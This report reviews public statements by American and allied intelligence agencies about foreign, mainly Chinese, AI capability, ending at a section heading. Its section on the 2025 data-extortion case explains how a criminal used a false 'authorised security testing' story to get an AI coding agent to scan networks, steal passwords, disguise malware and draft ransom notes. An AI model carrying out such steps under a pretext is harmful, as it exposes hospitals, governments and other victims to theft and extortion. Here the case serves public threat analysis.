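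The silence is weak evidence that the two countries weren't using AI. Microsoft and OpenAI reported that an Iranian group used OpenAI's models to help write deceptive emails and that a North Korean group used them to research experts on defence. They disclosed this a few weeks too late for the 2024 assessment, but more than a year before the cut-off for the 2025 one. ODNI may have considered these uses too minor for a short report in which missiles, nuclear programmes and stolen cryptocurrency took priority.

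### Using AI and building it

A state can use good models without building them. It can download an open-weight model, pay for access to a commercial one through false accounts, or hire a contractor that does either. The American armed forces also rely on outside developers. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform that gives its staff Google's Gemini, and DefenseScoop reported plans to add xAI's Grok.

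In its 2025 assessment, ODNI considered Russia's deepfakes highly capable, but it also wrote in the same part that Russia's few chip-makers had mastered production only down to 65 nanometres and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. The leading manufacturers reached 65 nanometres around 2006. Russia couldn't train a frontier model on chips like that, so it would need foreign hardware.

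A small calculation shows how little such evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain state can build frontier models, and then learns that it makes deepfakes. The analyst would expect deepfakes from 90 percent of states that can build such models and from 80 percent of states that can't. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how easy deepfakes are to make. The new estimate is

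(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percent. The discovery has barely changed the analyst's view, because states without frontier models make deepfakes nearly as often as states with them.

A state's use of AI would be better evidence of its own AI progress if the task required one of the best models and the state had no access to anyone else's. None of the uses that ODNI attributed to China or Russia clearly meets both conditions. For example, free software has been able to generate realistic profile pictures since 2019.

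## What have intelligence officials added in testimony to Congress?

Intelligence officials' testimony has been more vivid than the written assessments and sometimes franker, but hardly more precise about how good foreign AI is. Officials have told Congress what Xi Jinping hopes to gain from AI, where Russia was using it, and how criminals misuse it. At both threat hearings in March 2026, DNI Tulsi Gabbard repeated the written ranking of China as the most capable competitor. She did not say in either opening statement how far behind China was, and nobody asked her at the Senate hearing.

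In her opening statements, Gabbard told both committees that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. Officials' answers to questions carry less weight because the agencies haven't reviewed them.

### Haines in 2023 and 2024

Coats's 2019 assessment was written testimony, so only the officials' spoken remarks could add to it. Since 2021 the DNI's opening statement has been a separate, much shorter text, so the DNI has to choose what to include.

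*DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2023), the prepared remarks of then-DNI Avril Haines, repeats almost word for word the report's general warning that AI was spreading faster than governments could shape norms. It leaves out the report's one sentence about China's rapidly improving AI. The omission is weak evidence of disagreement, since Haines had only a few minutes to cover threats from around the world.

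Haines did comment on a speech Xi gave two days before she testified, which was too recent for the report, whose information ended seven weeks before the hearing. Xi had accused the United States of suppressing China. Haines said the speech probably reflected, among other things, his growing worries about China's "indigenous technology innovation". This suggests that the intelligence community thought Xi was dissatisfied with China's technical progress, but she did not single out AI.

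A year later, Haines gave an economic reason for China's interest in AI. In *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2024), she said Xi "is counting on" investments in AI, robotics and high-performance computing to raise productivity, as China faced an ageing population, a shrinking property market and youth unemployment of about 14.9 percent. She said Xi was also increasingly worried that the United States could interfere with these plans, so China had changed how it retaliated economically and was now imposing some real costs on American companies.

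These remarks are about China's aims and don't show how good its AI was. But they help explain why American pressure might not persuade Beijing to give up on AI. If Xi needs the technology to revive a slowing economy, he will still need it when export controls make it harder to get.

Haines also said that generative AI matters for propaganda because states and other groups no longer need to master a language to produce false content that people might believe.

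Answering questions at the 2024 hearing, Haines was even more specific, saying that Russia "is deploying AI tools" in its influence efforts in Ukraine, according to Defense One. That fits the written edition's mixed wording on Russia, if Russia was already using such tools in the war zone but had not clearly used them against the West.

William Burns, then the CIA director, said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. His example went beyond the written edition, whose passages on generative AI and propaganda dealt with governments. Brett Holmgren, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau, predicted that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources.

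None of these three answers helps to rank countries. A group that makes a recruitment video with AI has probably used somebody else's software.

### The weeks after DeepSeek

At his confirmation hearing for CIA director on 15 January 2025, John Ratcliffe told senators that whoever won the race in emerging technologies would dominate the world. He was describing the stakes, and did not say in that remark who he thought was winning. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model five days later.

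The annual threat hearings followed on 25 and 26 March 2025, two months after R1's release. In her opening statement to the Senate, Gabbard called China the United States' "most capable strategic competitor". She used a very similar phrase about AI a year later, but in 2025 she was referring to Chinese power as a whole.

Much of the public attention went instead to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in which senior officials had discussed planned strikes in Yemen. *The Atlantic* had revealed the chat the day before the Senate hearing, after one of the officials accidentally added the magazine's editor to it. CNN's *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Hearing To Examine Worldwide Threats* (2025) records Senator Ron Wyden asking Gabbard and Ratcliffe whether they would cooperate with an audit, and Ratcliffe defending the use of the app. House members also asked about the chat,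 as well as Russia, China and emerging threats, according to Lawfare's *House Intelligence Committee Holds Worldwide Threats Hearing*.

### Gabbard's two statements in March 2026

Gabbard presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate committee on 18 March and to the House committee the next day. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) are nearly the same on AI, with one notable difference.

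| Subject | Written assessment | Senate, 18 March | House, 19 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rank | "Most capable competitor" | Same | Same |
| US lead | Stated | Implied by China's rank | Implied by China's rank and aim |
| Aim of displacing the US by 2030 | Included | Left out | Included |
| China's talent, data and state funding | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Advanced chips | Included | Left out | Left out |
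| Size of the gap | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Gabbard probably left the 2030 aim out of her Senate statement to save time. It was in the prepared remarks that ODNI published. She told the Senate committee that she had skipped some passages because time was running long, after Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, asked about a missing paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. She read out the AI sentence in the House a day later, so the omission doesn't show that the IC had changed its assessment.

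Gabbard told both committees that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" the cyber threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups. This was more definite than the written assessment, which had said only that AI could influence cyber attack and defence. Her forecast is still hard to check because it gives no date or starting rate.

She said people must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This describes a system that acts against its owners' wishes better than it describes an ordinary targeting tool. But "may" doesn't specify a probability, and she described no case in which a machine had done this.

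### The data-extortion case

As an example of AI in cyber operations, Gabbard said that in August 2025 "cyber actors used an AI tool" to extort government, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions in several countries. Defense One called this a "China-run" operation. Gabbard did not link the case to China or any other country at either hearing.

She didn't name the tool either, but the month and the unusual mix of victims match a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributed the operation to "a cybercriminal". The criminal used Claude Code, a program that can write software and run commands on a computer, and may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month.

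The method shows how much of the work one person could hand over:

- The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with a cover story that this was authorised security testing.
- Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access connections for weaknesses and helped to collect passwords and move through the victims' networks.
- It produced malicious programs disguised as Microsoft tools so that security software would miss them.
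- It sorted the stolen files, which included medical and financial records, and analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom.
- It wrote ransom notes for individual victims. The demands mostly ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and the criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' computers.

The only clue to the criminal's background is a request to communicate in Russian, which appears in a simulated version of the instruction file. The request is not evidence of a link to China, and it is only weak evidence of any nationality, because people speak Russian in many countries and a criminal might choose a language to mislead investigators.

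Defense One may have confused this case with another. The same Anthropic report has a separate entry on a Chinese hacker who used Claude. In November 2025 Anthropic also disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Either case would have been a better example for an assessment of foreign states, and both were public well before the hearings.

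Another case in the report was also relevant to Gabbard's subject. Anthropic found that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies under false pretences, and that they seemed unable to do basic technical work without it. The 2026 assessment hadn't linked this kind of job fraud to AI.

The extortion case is therefore good evidence that AI can let one criminal do the work of a team, but it doesn't show foreign AI progress, since the criminal used an American model.

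### What the senators asked in 2026

At the Senate intelligence hearing on 18 March 2026, no senator asked which country was ahead in AI or how large the gap was (Rev, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26*, 2026). Senators spent most of the session on the war with Iran, and Democrats also pressed Gabbard about her presence when the FBI seized 2020 election ballots in Georgia.

The longest discussion of AI was about fraud. Senator James Lankford said AI was helping international scammers, and cited an FBI figure of almost $17 billion in assumed losses for 2024. Kash Patel, the FBI director, replied that many of the scammers worked from compounds in Southeast Asia and that the Chinese Communist Party backed the building of these compounds to hurt Americans. Patel offered no evidence for this accusation in the open session, and it is unrelated to the quality of Chinese AI.

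Warner complained that, for the first time since 2017, the written assessment did not discuss foreign attempts to influence American elections. Gabbard answered that it followed the priorities the president had set, and said the agencies were still watching for such threats. The assessment also lacked material on the use of AI in propaganda, and her answer suggests that this was more likely due to a choice of topics than to a finding that the activity had stopped.

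Several witnesses deferred questions about Iran and Russia to a closed session later that day. Any questions senators asked about the AI gap in that session are not in the public record.

### The CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency

CIA directors have said more about their agency's own efforts than about China's progress. At his confirmation hearing in February 2021, Burns named China and technology as two of his four priorities. In March 2026, Ratcliffe said that the CIA's collection of foreign intelligence had risen by 25 percent overall, 100 percent on China and 45 percent on "tech and AI".

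These are the most exact numbers about AI from the 2026 Senate hearing, and they measure the CIA's activity. Ratcliffe gave no starting point, so the 45 percent could mean 45 extra reports or 4,500. He also combined AI with the rest of technology, so nobody can tell how much of the increase concerned AI. More collection might improve later judgements, but the numbers don't show whether the new reports changed anybody's view of China.

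At the same hearing, William Hartman, who was leading the NSA, answered questions about cyber reservists and a surveillance law. James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spoke mostly about Iran and Ukraine. Paul Nakasone had said more about AI outside Congress when he was NSA director. At the National Press Club in Washington in September 2023, he said that the United States had an advantage in AI and should not take it for granted.

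Nakasone said directly which country was ahead, two and a half years before ODNI ranked the two in an annual assessment. His remark suggests that the ranking itself was not too sensitive to publish in 2023. Like ODNI later, he didn't say how big the American advantage was.

The DIA also gives the armed services committees a written statement on threats each year. The statement represents one agency and covers foreign military power. In 2025, the DIA listed AI among several technologies that were rapidly changing the nature of conflict. That judgement concerns warfare in general and doesn't place any country ahead of another.

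### What former officials told Congress

Former officials can speak more freely, but their testimony is personal opinion without the IC's authority. Two House hearings in the summer of 2026 relied on former officials.

On 25 June David Shedd, a former acting director of the DIA, appeared before the House Select Committee on China. Some witnesses argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that lawmakers described a growing Chinese effort to acquire American AI through spying, hacking and commercial investment, which can be legal.

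The House Intelligence Committee held its hearing on 21 July. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) summarised the former officials' message, in the outlet's own words, as a warning that US agencies had "not kept pace" with China's efforts to steal technology. H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018, said that "the counterintelligence threat has lagged way behind", presumably meaning the response to the threat. He said the fight against terrorism after September 2001 drew away people and money that could have gone into tracking Chinese spies in American companies.

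The explanation is plausible, but McMaster left the White House when companies such as OpenAI were far less important than they are now. He has less direct knowledge than a serving official of how the agencies protect them today.

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. He said counterintelligence, which has traditionally protected government secrets, needed rethinking because private firms hold so much of what China wants. He was reasoning about what a spy service would sensibly target and didn't describe a particular theft. Christopher Wray had given a similar warning about stolen models in 2024, when he was FBI director.

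Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, came closest to answering both questions about the AI race. He said the United States had "a large structural advantage in AI" because democracies dominate chip production, and he wanted stricter enforcement against smuggling to stop China from catching up. He was arguing for a policy as well as assessing the race, and he criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports.

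"Large" goes further than anything in the annual assessments, but it describes only the advantage in chips. The gap between the best American and Chinese models could still be small, particularly if Chinese developers use their chips efficiently or train their models on American models' answers.

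## What have British and other allied services said in public?

British and other allied services have said even less than ODNI about how good China is at AI. British analysts have published AI forecasts with dates and probabilities, which the ATA rarely includes, but the forecasts don't mention specific countries. British spy chiefs have talked about China in speeches, but they rarely discuss its AI and give no probabilities. Their strongest claim came in May 2026, when the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, called China "a tech superpower". South Korean and Taiwanese services have named DeepSeek and other Chinese products, mainly to warn people about privacy and slanted answers.

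Britain has no equivalent of the ATA, so there is no yearly public report from all its intelligence agencies. Readers have to piece together the agencies' views from occasional papers and from speeches by the heads of three agencies. MI5 deals with threats inside the United Kingdom, MI6 (officially the Secret Intelligence Service, or SIS) collects intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes most of the technical papers, is part of GCHQ.

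### The British probability yardstick

British analysts have their own scale of terms for expressing likelihood, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the scale's seven ranges.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | about 25–35% |
| realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
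| likely, probable | about 55–75% |
| highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The same word can mean different things in British and American assessments. "Unlikely" covers ten percentage points on the British scale and 25 on the American one, so it is more informative in a British paper. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and it has no term for an event that is exactly as likely as not, which the American scale calls a "roughly even chance".

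"Realistic possibility" is the easiest British term to misread. On the yardstick it means slightly less than even odds, but in ordinary speech people might use it for a one in ten chance that they want taken seriously.

Analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. That last factor would presumably lower confidence in judgements about AI. The three British papers on AI discussed below give no confidence ratings, and neither do ODNI's recent passages on AI.

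### Forecasts with dates but no countries

The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper drew on intelligence assessments, published research and expert advice. The NCSC then published two papers on hacking, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The table gives their main dated forecasts.

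| Source | Forecast | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Technical progress slows in the period to 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| | Developers release larger and better LLMs by 2025 | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial frontier models by 2025 | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
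| | Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing, by 2025 | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| | AI-made media form a large share of online content by 2026 | "Could" | Not given |
| NCSC, 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| | Attackers achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
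| NCSC, 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks appear by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| | Skilled attackers use AI automation to avoid detection and work at larger scale by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| | AI improves skilled attackers' discovery of unknown software flaws by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| | Everybody has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | 5% or less |
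| | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |

A British paper published in October 2023 stated that progress in generative AI since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations", and put the chance of a slowdown by 2025 at about one in three or less. The paper is clearer about the pace of the technology than any ATA.

The forecast that open-source models would stay behind the commercial frontier matters most for judging China, although it mentions no country. In practice, these were mostly open-weight models, and the best known at the time was Meta's Llama 2, an American model. Chinese companies later published most of the best open-weight models, so the forecast became, in part, a forecast about Chinese developers. It doesn't cover models those developers didn't release.

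The phrase "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The paper also refers to "the next 18 months", which would run to April 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the choice of end date affects which models a fair test of the forecast would include.

One of the forecasts, that AI-made media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, gives no probability and doesn't define "large". This wording hints at a judgement without making it clear, which the government's guidance on the yardstick warns analysts against.

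### What the 2023 paper left out

The 2023 paper excluded the military uses of generative AI and said that the risks were hard to assess, partly because of a "lack of consensus on how to measure and compare performance" of AI models. ODNI has never offered this explanation for saying so little about the gap between American and Chinese models, but it would apply equally well. The measurement problem is a better reason for not giving an exact figure than for saying nothing, since a rough range would still be useful.

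The British paper included two measures that ODNI's assessments lack. One was a count of notable AI systems by the type of team that built them. In 2014 academic teams built 13 of 20 such systems and companies built two. In 2022 companies built 20 of 21, and a mixed team built the other. The count shows why governments had to watch companies more closely, but it isn't broken down by country.

The other measure was the amount of computation used to train AI systems. The chart's written description gives a rise from about 0.1 "Peta" operations per second to over 10 billion operations per second. Taken literally, that would be a fall, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰. The authors probably meant total operations, counted in units of 10¹⁵, which would make it a rise from about

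0.1 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁵ operations,

or a factor of 100 billion since 2010. This chart doesn't separate countries either.

In an unusual admission, the paper also judged it "highly likely" (an 80 to 90 percent chance) that governments would not have full insight into private companies' progress. This presumably applied to the British government's knowledge of friendly companies as well as foreign ones.

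### Hackers sorted by skill

In 2024 the NCSC estimated how much AI would help attackers over the next two years, grouping them by ability instead of nationality. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
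| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

"Uplift" is an improvement on what a group could already do, so the table doesn't mean that a beginner with a chatbot is more dangerous than a foreign intelligence service. Beginners gain most at deception because they start from a low base. Help with writing a fluent email makes more difference to somebody who used to make spelling mistakes than to a service that employs linguists.

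The NCSC described its top group as "highly skilled in AI and cyber" but didn't name the states in that group. China is an obvious candidate, since the NCSC's annual reviews call it a highly sophisticated and capable cyber actor. If China belongs in the top group, the NCSC rated its hackers' AI skills highly as early as January 2024. This is an inference from two separate documents, and the NCSC hasn't stated it.

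According to the same paper, AI might produce malicious software that security filters would miss, but only if it was trained on good examples. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", meaning a chance slightly below even, that highly capable states already had large enough collections of malicious software to train such a model. It didn't estimate whether any of them had built one.

The NCSC also based its 2024 forecasts on the stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as AGI, during the period. A breakthrough would have made the forecasts inapplicable rather than wrong. In 2025 the NCSC dropped this assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75 percent chance on its own yardstick. This probably makes the detailed forecasts to 2027 a little less reliable.

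Two British forecasts about automated hacking differ in scope. In 2023 the British government thought it unlikely that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking" by 2025. In 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that fully automated, end-to-end *advanced* attacks would appear by 2027. A program that broke into a poorly defended network without human help would count against the first forecast if it appeared by 2025, but not against the second. The NCSC may have come to think automation of simple attacks more likely, although it didn't explain the change.

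One of the 2025 forecasts is also conditional. The NCSC gave a 40 to 50 percent chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 *if* defences lagged or stayed the same. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance of that, and only a 10 percent chance of greater vulnerability otherwise. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall probability of

0.45 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31,

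or 31 percent, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick.

In its 2025 paper, the NCSC wrote that in the near term only highly capable states, with enough money, data and expertise, could use the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It added that the release of capable open-source models "likely lowers the barrier" to building similar ones. The NCSC published the paper less than four months after DeepSeek released R1, but didn't mention the company.

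### What British officials and politicians have said about China

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians who can see secret material, published a report on China in July 2023. It described China's ambition to become a technological and economic superpower on which other countries rely, and called the resources Britain had devoted to the threat "completely inadequate". The committee questioned the intelligence agencies, but its conclusions don't carry the agencies' authority.

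The British committee described China's aim as making other countries dependent, whereas ODNI described it as displacing the United States as the AI leader. China could make other countries dependent without having the best AI in the world, because cheap models that are good enough for most companies could do that. The House chairmen's report of November 2026 described American businesses adopting Chinese models for roughly those reasons.

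British spy chiefs have made a few authoritative statements about technology as a whole. In a lecture at Imperial College London in April 2021, Jeremy Fleming, then GCHQ's director, warned that "players who don't share our values or follow the rules" could end up shaping key technologies, as Brogan reports in *GCHQ Director*. Fleming also said that significant leadership in technology was moving east. ODNI had written that same month that China was the main challenger to American technological leadership. Fleming's wording was somewhat stronger because it described leadership as already moving.

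Richard Moore, then the chief of MI6, spoke more directly about AI. In November 2021 he described the effort Britain's adversaries were making, saying that they were pouring money and ambition into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology.

In July 2023 Moore gave a speech in Prague. SCMP's *Britain’s MI6 chief says his spies are using AI to disrupt flow* summarised one of his warnings as saying that the West was falling behind its rivals in the AI race, and reported that China was MI6's "greatest priority". If the summary is accurate, this is the most pessimistic British statement about AI, and it is hard to reconcile with NSA director Paul Nakasone's statement two months later that the United States had an advantage. Moore may have meant a particular use of AI, such as espionage, or the newspaper may have overstated his point. In the same speech he said that MI6 and its allies intended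 to win the race to master the safe and ethical use of AI, which suggests he did not think the race was lost.

### "A tech superpower"

Keast-Butler (2024) called China "the epoch-defining challenge" in *CYBERUK 2024*, her first speech as GCHQ director to Britain's main government cyber security conference. The remark concerned Chinese power in general. She also made a diplomatic point, noting that China had signed the declaration from the Bletchley summit.

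Two years later she went further, saying in GCHQ's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park on 27 May, that China "is now a tech superpower with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities". This wording comes from the text reproduced in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) has "science and tech superpower" instead, possibly because the spoken and prepared versions differed slightly.

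ODNI had used almost the same phrase in 2024, when it wrote that China "seeks to become a world S&T superpower". The GCHQ lecture described China as already being one. Neither agency defined "superpower", and they may have different standards, so the difference doesn't show that China crossed a threshold in between. The term also covers far more than AI, and a country can qualify through telecommunications equipment, batteries and satellites while its best language models are still in second place.

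Keast-Butler came closer to a ranking when she said in the lecture that in technology and data there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead". By saying "stay ahead", she implied that the allies were still leading in May 2026 and that their lead was at risk. But "our allies" includes the United States, so her statement would be true even if American companies were ahead of China and British ones were far behind it.

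Like ODNI two months earlier, she didn't say how large the lead was. She also didn't say when the window would close, so later events can't prove the warning wrong. Data was the only Chinese strength she came close to explaining. She said that AI could extract new value from data ever faster, which made data a strategic asset, and that China certainly recognised this.

The Washington Examiner's *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China’s aggression* (2026), an opinion article, argued that GCHQ's director had gone easy on Chinese espionage under pressure from the British government, which wanted Chinese investment. She did refer to "China's widespread cyber operations", though she spent much longer on Russia. Even if she was under such pressure, it probably had little effect on her remark about technology, because China has less reason to object to being called a superpower than to being accused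 of spying.

### Speeches that keep China and AI apart

Other British chiefs have discussed both China and AI without assessing Chinese AI. Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, gave China one sentence, calling it "a central part of the global transformation" of this century. She said more about AI, covering battlefield drones, states racing for "tech supremacy" and MI6's own use of the technology. We can infer little about MI6's view of Chinese AI from the omission, because she had said she would focus on Russia rather than survey threats worldwide.

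In his annual threat speech in October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, called China a daily threat to British security, according to PBS's *UK’s MI5 chief calls China a security threat as officials trade blame* (2025). The remark attracted attention because the prosecution of two men accused of spying for China had just collapsed. On AI, McCallum was concerned with systems that escape human control. He said AI might never "mean" harm but that it would be "reckless to ignore" its potential to cause it, according to iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025).

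AI featured more prominently in the speech a year later. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary, quotes McCallum as saying AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". He said MI5 had caught potential attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. His greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. These statements are about the use of AI, mostly by people who would rely on somebody else's model.

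In *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, Khanna (2026) reports that McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre and described a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China. The increase covers hostile activity in general, so it doesn't measure those states' AI. The new centre might eventually publish judgements about foreign AI, but its name suggests a broader interest in how any attacker could use AI.

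In early December 2026 SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported another such warning, in which a British spy chief spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, asked developers to open their laboratories to testing, and urged them to keep humans involved in key decisions. In March, ODNI had also called for human control of AI. Both warnings apply to American and British systems as much as to Chinese ones.

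### Canada, Australia and the Netherlands

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services appeared together in California and accused China of stealing technology on an unprecedented scale. They named AI among the fields at risk. The accusation, like ODNI's lists of Chinese methods, doesn't show how good the resulting AI is.

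Canada has come closest to combining a named country, AI and a probability. In March 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that China, Russia and Iran would "very likely" use AI tools to try to interfere in that year's election. It also said that foreign states, particularly China, were collecting billions of pieces of data on politicians and citizens around the world, which AI could help their analysts search. The election judgement is more specific than anything in the British papers, but it treats the three countries alike even though their ability to build AI differs enormously. This suggests that it assesses their use of AI rather than their progress in building it.

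Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, looked ahead to 2030 in his February 2025 threat assessment. He expected AI to help people spread disinformation and convincing fakes. His forecast was about AI's effect on Australian society and didn't depend on which country made the best models.

Dutch military intelligence reported in April 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the Netherlands' semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces. The semiconductor targeting is relevant to AI because advanced AI depends on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes equipment used to produce them. It also suggests a Chinese weakness, since spies usually target things their country can't yet make or buy. But this is only indirect evidence about AI, because China wants better chips for many other purposes.

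### Warnings about DeepSeek and other Chinese products

In response to DeepSeek's sudden popularity, the Australian government ordered its departments on 4 February 2025 to remove the company's products from official devices, saying that they posed an unacceptable security risk. Taiwan had already told its public bodies not to use them.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service explained its objections in more detail a few days later. It said DeepSeek's app collected personal data "excessively", including typing patterns that can help identify users. The app stored data on servers in China. The service also found that the app's answers changed with the language of the question. For example, the app named Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean, but China when asked in Chinese.

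In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published a broader test of five Chinese AI apps against 15 security indicators, such as whether they collected users' locations.

| App | Developer | Indicators failed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

The bureau also reported that the apps gave answers in line with Beijing's positions on subjects such as Taiwan's status.

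These results can help people decide whether to install an app, but they are almost no evidence of how advanced the models are. An app can send personal data to China whether its model is poor or excellent. DeepSeek failed the fewest indicators, but that doesn't make it the best of the five at mathematics or programming. A ban is slightly better evidence of capability, because governments seldom prohibit software that nobody wants to use, though people might want a model because it is free.

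The warnings also apply differently to the app and to the model behind it. A company that runs one of DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own computers avoids the data collection problem, but it still gets the slanted answers that come from training, because the effects of training are in the weights it downloaded.

The Taiwanese bureau came closer to judging ability when it said that under certain conditions the apps could produce code for attacking computer networks. Producing working attack code takes some skill, but the finding also depends on how well the developer has trained its model to refuse. A model that refused more reliably might have scored better on this test and also been better at programming. American models can fail in the same way, as when a criminal used Claude Code for extortion in 2025.

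### How they compare with the American texts

ODNI's 2026 assessment gives the clearest ranking, and the British papers give the most probabilities. The services that name Chinese products don't assess how advanced those products are.

| Source | China's standing | Chinese AI developers or products named | Probabilities | Weaknesses discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, 2026 | Second to the United States | None | One "likely", about dependence | Dependence on the US for chips and AI |
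| UK government, 2023 | Not given | None | Many | Open models behind commercial ones, in any country |
| NCSC, 2024, and NCSC, 2025 | Not given | None | Many | Lack of data and expertise outside the most capable states |
| GCHQ lecture, 2026, in ThePrint | "Tech superpower", with the allies still ahead | None | None | None specific to AI |
| South Korean service, February 2025 | Not given | DeepSeek | None | Privacy and inconsistent answers |
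| Taiwanese bureau, November 2025 | Not given | Five | None | Privacy, security and slanted answers |

The British papers show that government analysts can publish checkable forecasts about AI. An analyst could use the same language for China, for example "it is unlikely that a Chinese model will match the best American model by the end of 2027". That forecast would need an agreed test for "match", but readers would learn far more from it than from "most capable competitor" or "tech superpower".

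American agencies have also said more about China's weaknesses. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 described China's shortage of high-performance AI chips in detail. The weakness Keast-Butler mentioned in her lecture was political. She called the partnerships of Britain's adversaries "strained" and "transactional".

ODNI and GCHQ both implied in the spring of 2026 that the West was ahead and that its lead was under pressure. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked separately. GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence for 80 years, as Keast-Butler pointed out, and staff of each work in the other's offices. If ODNI and GCHQ relied on the same intercepted messages, or on the same American companies' tests of Chinese models, they could both have made the same mistake.

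## What do independent measures show about China's standing?

Since 2023 the best American AI models have stayed ahead of the best Chinese ones on most broad measures, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. In 2026 the lead was about 3 percent in some rankings. US government testers put two leading Chinese models six and eight months behind, and on the hardest mathematics test the best American models scored more than twice as high as China's most celebrated model of the year. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models and often charge less.

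### Scores, months and inputs

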